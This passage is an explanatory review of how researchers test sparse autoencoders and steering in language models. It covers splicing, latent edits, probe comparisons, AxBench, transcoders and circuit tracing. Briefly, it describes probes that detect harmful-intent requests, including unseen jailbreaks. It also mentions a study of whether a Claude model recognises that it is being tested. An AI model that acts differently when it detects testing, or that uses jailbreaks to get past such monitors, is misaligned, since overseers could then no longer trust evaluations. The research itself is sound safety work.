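| Network with random weights | The score reflects something the network learned, though not for every latent | The score can't separate learned features from patterns in the text, but the features may still be real |
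| SAE with frozen parts | Training the frozen part improved the score | The score isn't evidence that the SAE found the network's features |
| Artificial data with known features | The method can work under those conditions | Good reconstruction from this method doesn't imply correct features |
| New random seed | The network, data and loss together lead to this latent, which could still be an artifact of the loss | The exact direction is in doubt, but the region around it may recur |
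| Different training text | The latent doesn't depend on one dataset | The feature may be an artifact of the first dataset or too rare in the second |
| Larger dictionary | The latent isn't just a by-product of a small dictionary | The latent may have been a mixture, or the larger SAE may have split it because L0 was too low |
| Separately trained network | Both networks distinguish the same inputs, perhaps because of the texts they share | The second network may lack the feature, or its SAE may have missed it |

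## Testing whether the network uses the recovered features

A latent can recur in every training run and still describe something that the network never uses. Suppose a network draws animals on request. Its early layers turn the request into fifty numbers for traits such as height, furriness and tail length, and its later layers draw the picture from those numbers alone. An SAE trained on the later layers might well find a latent for giraffes, because all giraffes have similar values and most requests are for other animals. But nothing in the drawing process depends on the category "giraffe". If a researcher set the fifty numbers to suitable values, the network could draw a unicorn even if there were none in its training data.

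*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes "features of the activations", which describe patterns in the data, from "features of the model", which are the variables the network uses in its computations. It argues that any method analysing one layer's activations in isolation, as a standard SAE does, is likely to find features of the activations.

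One of the post's examples is a layer of ten neurons that together compute x². Each neuron outputs ReLU(aᵢx + bᵢ), and the next set of weights, w, combines the ten outputs to approximate x². The activations can also vary in nine directions perpendicular to w, but later layers receive only the component along w. An SAE cannot distinguish w from the other directions, because the difference lies in the weights that follow. In a realistic network, thousands of such calculations would overlap in one layer. The unused directions might look interpretable, since each would be active during some recognisable task.

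Sparsity also doesn't show that the network uses the recovered features. An SAE merges "blue" and "square" into one feature if that makes the code sparser, but the network's later layers can compute with either the merged feature or the separate ones.

The problem may be less severe in language models. A language model performs a huge number of unrelated tasks but only a few at a time, so even a compact set of variables for one task is inactive most of the time. A dictionary of limited size also cannot hold a latent for every combination of values in every task, which pushes it towards representing the separate variables instead.

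A commenter on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* adds that latents can be useful even if the network divides things differently. For example, the effects of "red square" and "red circle" on later layers together reveal the effect of "red". One of the post's authors replied that the same is true of individual neurons, which contain all the information, and that the whole task is to work out how the network combines it. The authors don't consider their argument conclusive. The most direct way to settle a particular case is to intervene in the network.

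### Putting the reconstruction back into the network

In a splicing test, a researcher runs the network up to the SAE's layer, replaces the activation x with the reconstruction x̂, and lets the remaining layers finish. Any damage appears as a rise in the network's prediction loss, which is high when the network gives the correct next token a low probability. A common score is

loss recovered = (L_removed − L_spliced) / (L_removed − L_original)

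where L_removed is the loss when zeros or an average replace the activation. If the original loss is 3.0, the spliced loss 3.2 and the loss with the activation removed 10, the score is 97%. This sounds better than it is, because removing a whole layer's activation is so destructive that almost anything looks good beside it. When Gao and colleagues spliced their SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4, the loss rose to roughly that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

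A small reconstruction error can do this much damage because MSE counts an error equally in every direction, while the network is far more sensitive to some directions than to others. For a small error e, the change in one of the network's outputs is approximately

change in output ≈ g · e

where g is the gradient, the sensitivity of that output to each direction of the activation. Suppose an SAE makes an error of 1 in a direction with a sensitivity of 0.01, and an error of 0.1 in a direction with a sensitivity of 20. The first error makes up 99% of the squared error but changes the output by only 0.01. The other changes it by 2.

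Splicing tests the dictionary as a whole, so a perfect score is weak evidence about any single latent. For example, a dictionary with absorbed features could pass.

A stricter version also checks what happens when the reconstruction is missing. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, ran both tests on a task that researchers already understand well in GPT-2. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the network should continue with "Mary". Makelov and colleagues measured how strongly it preferred "Mary" to "John" after each of two replacements:

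- **Sufficiency:** the reconstruction replaces the activation. If the preference survives, the reconstruction contains what the task needs.
- **Necessity:** the average activation plus the SAE's remainder, x − x̂, replaces the activation. If the preference survives here, the SAE has missed something that the task can use.

SAEs trained only on sentences of this kind did well on both tests, but SAEs trained on general text did not. Makelov and colleagues suspect that the general training text was a poor fit for the task.

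### Changing one latent

To test a single latent, a researcher edits its value and compares the effect with its label. The usual method adds the SAE's remainder back in, so that reconstruction errors don't affect the result. Setting latent i from its current value fᵢ to a new value α then comes to

x′ = x + (α − fᵢ)wᵢ

where wᵢ is the latent's direction. When Templeton and colleagues raised a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Researchers call this kind of intervention steering.

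Labels often come from the text that activates a latent, which can be a poor guide to what the latent does. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured what activates a latent separately from its effect on the output in Gemma 2 models. They listed the 20 tokens that each latent's direction most promotes, according to the matrix that turns the network's final activations into predictions. A latent's input score is the share of its most activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they increased the latent's activation while the network continued the neutral phrase "In my experience," and measured the probability and rank of the highest-ranked token from the list.

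Few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the network, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and latents in the last third tended to show the reverse. A latent for "hair" in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and raising it moderately produced fluent sentences about a girl's hair. A latent in layer 8 that responded to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Raising it moderately had no clear effect, and raising it further made the network repeat "school".

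That second result is still informative. "School" is a likely word after "primary", so the network behaved as if it had just read "primary", which fits the latent's role as a detector. A latent can therefore fail at steering even though the network uses it, so a test of an early latent should include predictions about its effect on later steps as well as on the topic of the text. The test must also support the latent's label, which it did not do for the supposed reasoning latents in Ma and colleagues' study.

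An edit can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that changing an activation along some direction can have exactly the intended effect by activating a pathway that is normally dormant. Suppose direction c tracks whether a sentence is about Mary or John, but no later layer reads it. Direction d strongly affects the answer but has the same value on both sentences:

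| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence about Mary | 1 | 0 |
| Sentence about John | −1 | 0 |
| Mary sentence after the edit | 0 | −1 |

The edit takes a direction halfway between c and d and sets the Mary sentence's value along it to the John sentence's value. This changes d from 0 to −1, which changes the answer. In normal use, d never varies with the name and c has no effect, even though the result makes it look as though the network stores the name along the edited direction.

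Checking whether an edited activation resembles a real one can help detect this. Very strong edits are a particular concern because they push activations well outside their normal range. Turning a latent off on text where it is normally active is a gentler test, and moving the activation the same distance in a random direction shows how much disruption to expect from any edit of that size.

### Comparing latents with features built from labels

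Even a successful edit needs something to compare it with. Makelov and colleagues used labels to build a dictionary for the Mary and John task, which showed how precise an edit could be. Each sentence has three attributes that earlier research had found to matter. They are the name that should come next, the repeated name, and which of the two appears first. The direction for each value is a difference between averages:

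u(next name = Mary) = (average activation when the next name is Mary) − (overall average)

To change the next name from Mary to Alex, they subtracted the direction for Mary and added the one for Alex. They counted an edit as accurate if the network then made the same prediction as when they inserted the activation from a real sentence about Alex.

With an SAE, they allowed an equally simple edit: removing one latent and adding another. They also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed, because an SAE with a separate latent for every combination of names and positions could otherwise have succeeded by replacing the whole activation, without separating the attributes.

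SAEs with an L1 penalty did much worse than the labelled dictionary. TopK SAEs and gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, were competitive with it, especially when the researchers searched for the best latents for each edit instead of choosing them by their interpretation. Freezing the SAE's directions at random values made the edits much less accurate, so this test detected a benefit of training that some of the benchmarks used by Korznikov and colleagues did not.

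The competitive SAEs had favourable conditions, since they had trained on the task's own sentences and the researchers gave the TopK version three active latents, one for each attribute. General SAEs with an L1 penalty did even worse than the L1 version trained for the task. The results show that an SAE can recover variables that a network uses, at least when its data and sparsity suit the task, but not that a general dictionary has done so for some other task.

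### Comparing latents with ordinary probes

If latents match the network's concepts, they should also help with practical tasks, such as classifying text from the network's activations. Researchers already do this with linear probes, which take little compute. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared latents with linear probes on 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. They expected latents to help most when the training data were scarce, unbalanced, partly mislabelled or different from the test data.

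To make the comparison realistic, they imagined a researcher who tries several methods and keeps whichever does best on validation data. They tested whether adding SAE probes to those methods improved the results on new data. On average, the SAE probes made no meaningful difference when labels were scarce or unbalanced. In direct comparisons, an ordinary linear probe did at least as well as an SAE probe with wrong labels and generally better on changed data. With plenty of good data, the researcher would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average accuracy would have fallen slightly.

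One failure was easy to trace to a latent for "living room" that responded more to the English words than to the concept. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, the latent scored 0.99 at identifying sentences containing the phrase in English, but only 0.64 when the sentences were in French.

The choice of baseline made a large difference. SAE probes beat ordinary probes 2.2% of the time when both used only the last token, and 19.6% of the time when the SAE probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text while the ordinary probes still used only the last token. The figure fell to 8.7% once Kantamneni and colleagues let the ordinary probes use the whole text too. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* suggests that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on tasks like these.

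At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested SAEs on detecting requests with harmful intent. They included jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) in the test data that weren't in the training data. Linear probes on the activations were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe on a single latent couldn't fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 latents could, but it did noticeably worse than the linear probes on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

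Smith and colleagues also fitted linear probes to the SAE's reconstructions, and these did significantly worse than probes on the original activations. The SAE had therefore discarded relevant information, so the poor results weren't only due to using a few latents. The researchers leave open whether the network has a single concept of harmful intent that the SAE missed, or whether the linear probe succeeded by combining many concepts.

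Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that these experiments don't test whether an SAE has found the right concepts. He argued that a probe that uses only a few latents might generalise no better than an ordinary one even if the SAE were perfect. He thinks a fairer test is whether a person who understands the latents can use that knowledge to decide which ones a classifier should ignore. A member of the Google team replied that SAEs should be useful for tasks people care about, and that such a large gap suggests the SAEs have failed to find the right concepts.

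Both points have merit. The probe on reconstructions is direct evidence that information was lost, even if one doubts the value of sparse probes. But a linear probe's success shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it, which was the original problem. A linear probe is therefore a reasonable alternative for building a detector, but it isn't evidence about how the network works.

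### Comparing latents with other ways of steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting concepts and for steering a model's output towards them. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers across two Gemma 2 models, taken from the published labels of SAE latents. For detection, each method had to separate texts that contained a concept from texts that didn't. For steering, a language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so it is low if any one of them is low.

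| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing) | Steering (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a few added weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between two averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
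| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was among the best detectors but one of the worst at steering, which shows that a direction can contain information and still give little control. The two SAE rows suggest that faulty labels caused most of the poor detection, since choosing each latent with labelled examples raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. Choosing latents this way didn't improve steering.

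Arad and colleagues responded by choosing latents for their effect. In the larger model, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 gave steering scores of 0.546 and 0.470 at the two layers, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 for the original SAEs and 0.602 and 0.580 for LoRA. The filter accounts for only part of this roughly threefold improvement over the original SAEs. Arad and colleagues' own SAEs scored 0.293 and 0.387 without it, so it improved the scores by a factor of 1.9 at one layer and 1.2 at the other. The rest is due to other differences between the experiments. The filter also removes the concepts with the least effective latents, while the other methods' scores cover all the concepts.

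Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the published labels with tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They looked for latents that were often active in posts with a particular tag, such as "baseball", and rarely active in others. They also tuned the strength of the edit for each latent. On several of the sites, steering with these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but below prompting.

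Their selection of latents included Arad and colleagues' output score, but performance fell only modestly without it. Latents chosen mainly because they matched a human tag therefore had much of the predicted effect, which is good evidence that the network uses those directions. The evidence covers only the best matches, because each search kept at most 50 latent-tag pairs. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as a form of controlled damage and expect it to be more useful in research than in products.

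Other recent work looks for quicker ways to find latents that steer well. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the latents most correlated with a behaviour aren't the best set to steer with. Latents whose directions resemble a linear probe's tend to be about equally effective, so adding them can help when an SAE has split a concept among several latents. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) finds that the number and closeness of neighbouring directions partly predict how strong an edit a latent needs. They predict this less well in deeper layers, and in one model they predict only whether a latent will respond at all.

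### Training on what the network computes

All of these tests come after training. Another approach is to change the objective so that an SAE learns from the network's computations as well as its activations. Each alternative objective defines noise differently.

**End-to-end SAEs** learn from the network's output. The SAE's reconstruction goes through the remaining layers during training, and the loss compares the resulting predictions p̂ with the original predictions p:

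loss = KL(p ‖ p̂) + λS(f)

KL is a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. For a small reconstruction error e, it is approximately ½eᵀFe, where the matrix F is large in the directions that affect the predictions most. This is a weighted squared error, like the toy models' loss, but its weights come from the later layers instead of from importances set by hand.

An end-to-end SAE treats as noise anything that doesn't change the network's predictions on its training text. In the example with ten neurons, training wouldn't push it to encode the nine unused directions. But it might still learn a giraffe latent, because the sparsity penalty favors one latent that sets all fifty numbers over fifty separate ones that give the same picture. Its reconstructions could also produce the same predictions through different computations in the later layers, much like an edit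 that activates a dormant pathway. Adding a loss on the later layers' activations makes this less likely.

**Transcoders** imitate one part of the network. A transcoder receives the input to a block of neurons and learns to predict the block's output through a sparse code:

loss = ‖block(x) − x̂_out‖² + λS(f)

A transcoder treats information in its input as noise if that information doesn't affect the block's output. It treats anything that varies in the output as signal, whether or not later layers use it. In the ten-neuron example, a transcoder has to predict x² from x and is not trained on the nine unused directions. It may still need several latents to approximate the curve, so there might be no single latent for x².

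A commenter on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* gives an example where a transcoder doesn't help. If a block only rotates its input and the data lie on a complicated curve, the transcoder will learn latents for segments of the curve even though the network doesn't use the curve's shape. The post's authors agree that basic transcoders have many of the same problems as SAEs.

**Weight decomposition** divides the network's weights, instead of its activations, into simpler parts:

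W = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

The aim is to split the network into parts so that it needs only a few of them on any one input. Apollo Research adopted this approach because the weights contain everything about how the network computes. In the drawing network, the approach might separate the part that draws fur from the part that draws tails, with no part for giraffes. A part that never affects the output on the chosen inputs looks like noise, so the approach can miss a mechanism that operates only in rare situations. Researchers still need to examine inputs to find out what each part is for.

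**A decoder-free SAE** has no reconstruction at all. Oursland (2026), in *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, trains a single layer whose outputs dⱼ represent distances from learned prototypes:

loss = −log Σ exp(−dⱼ) − λ₁ Σ log Var(dⱼ) + λ₂ ‖Corr(d) − I‖²

The first term rewards having at least one prototype close to each input. The second penalises units that hardly vary, and the third penalises units that duplicate one another. There is no sparsity penalty, because competition between the units is enough to make each one specialise.

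On images of digits, the units learned digit prototypes. A linear probe on these units reached 93.4% accuracy, compared with 90.3% for a standard SAE with twice as many parameters. Oursland cautions that there were few trials. He also found that a lower loss didn't mean better features, so the loss doesn't show when training has succeeded.

In this model, a difference between two inputs is noise if it leaves their distances from the prototypes unchanged. The model could therefore lose small details and exact positions, as an autoencoder can, though for a different reason. Because the loss depends only on the inputs, applying it to a language model's activations would not show which directions the later layers use.

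### Tracing circuits and finding unknown concepts

Transcoders have provided some of the best evidence that the steps of a network's computation can be recovered. In circuit tracing, researchers replace blocks of neurons with transcoders and calculate how much each active latent contributes to later latents and to the output. The result is a graph of the computation for one prompt.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers used this method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph included latents for Texas between those for Dallas and the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas latents with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is a stronger result than steering a topic, because the edit changed an intermediate step and the model completed the remaining steps correctly.

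But the graphs are simplified. Another researcher, replying to Marks, praised this work partly because it relies on heavy pruning and some manual adjustment and doesn't assume the latents are the network's true units.

Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. That would explain why SAEs do poorly in comparisons with probes, which require a known concept and labels for it.

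Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that separated human writing from ChatGPT's but responded mainly to punctuation. This led them to notice that the AI texts in the dataset usually ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space, so a classifier could tell them apart without learning anything about style. Another latent responded to ungrammatical sentences, and its activations conflicted with many labels in a well-known dataset of grammatical judgements. A majority vote of three language models suggested that about 25% of the labels were wrong. On those examples, the single latent was more accurate than a linear probe trained on the original labels.

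In both cases, the researchers found they could have spotted the problem with an ordinary probe. Smith and colleagues also used SAEs to find misleading formatting in their data, but thought they would probably have found it without SAEs with more time. SAEs seem to have made the discoveries faster, partly because tools for describing latents already exist.

Marks puts more weight on cases where researchers know what is wrong but lack the data to fix it. In one experiment, he and his colleagues removed the influence of gender from a classifier that identifies people's professions from short biographies. Without labelled data that separated gender from profession, they had a person judge which latents were related to gender, then turned those off. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too. Marks concedes the task was easier than he had thought, but still expects the approach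 to help where nobody can delete the relevant words.

### How laboratories have changed their approach

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority after their results on harmful intent. They kept SAEs as a tool, mainly for investigating puzzling behaviour, and recommended that future work focus on the known faults of SAEs instead of better reconstruction and sparsity scores.

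In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) writes that his team now judges methods by how well they perform on measurable tasks linked to specific safety goals, and no longer aims for a complete account of a network. One of his examples comes from Anthropic's study of whether a Claude Sonnet model recognises that it is being tested, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

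Google has nevertheless continued to produce dictionaries for others to use. In December 2025, it released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and transcoders for its Gemma 3 models.
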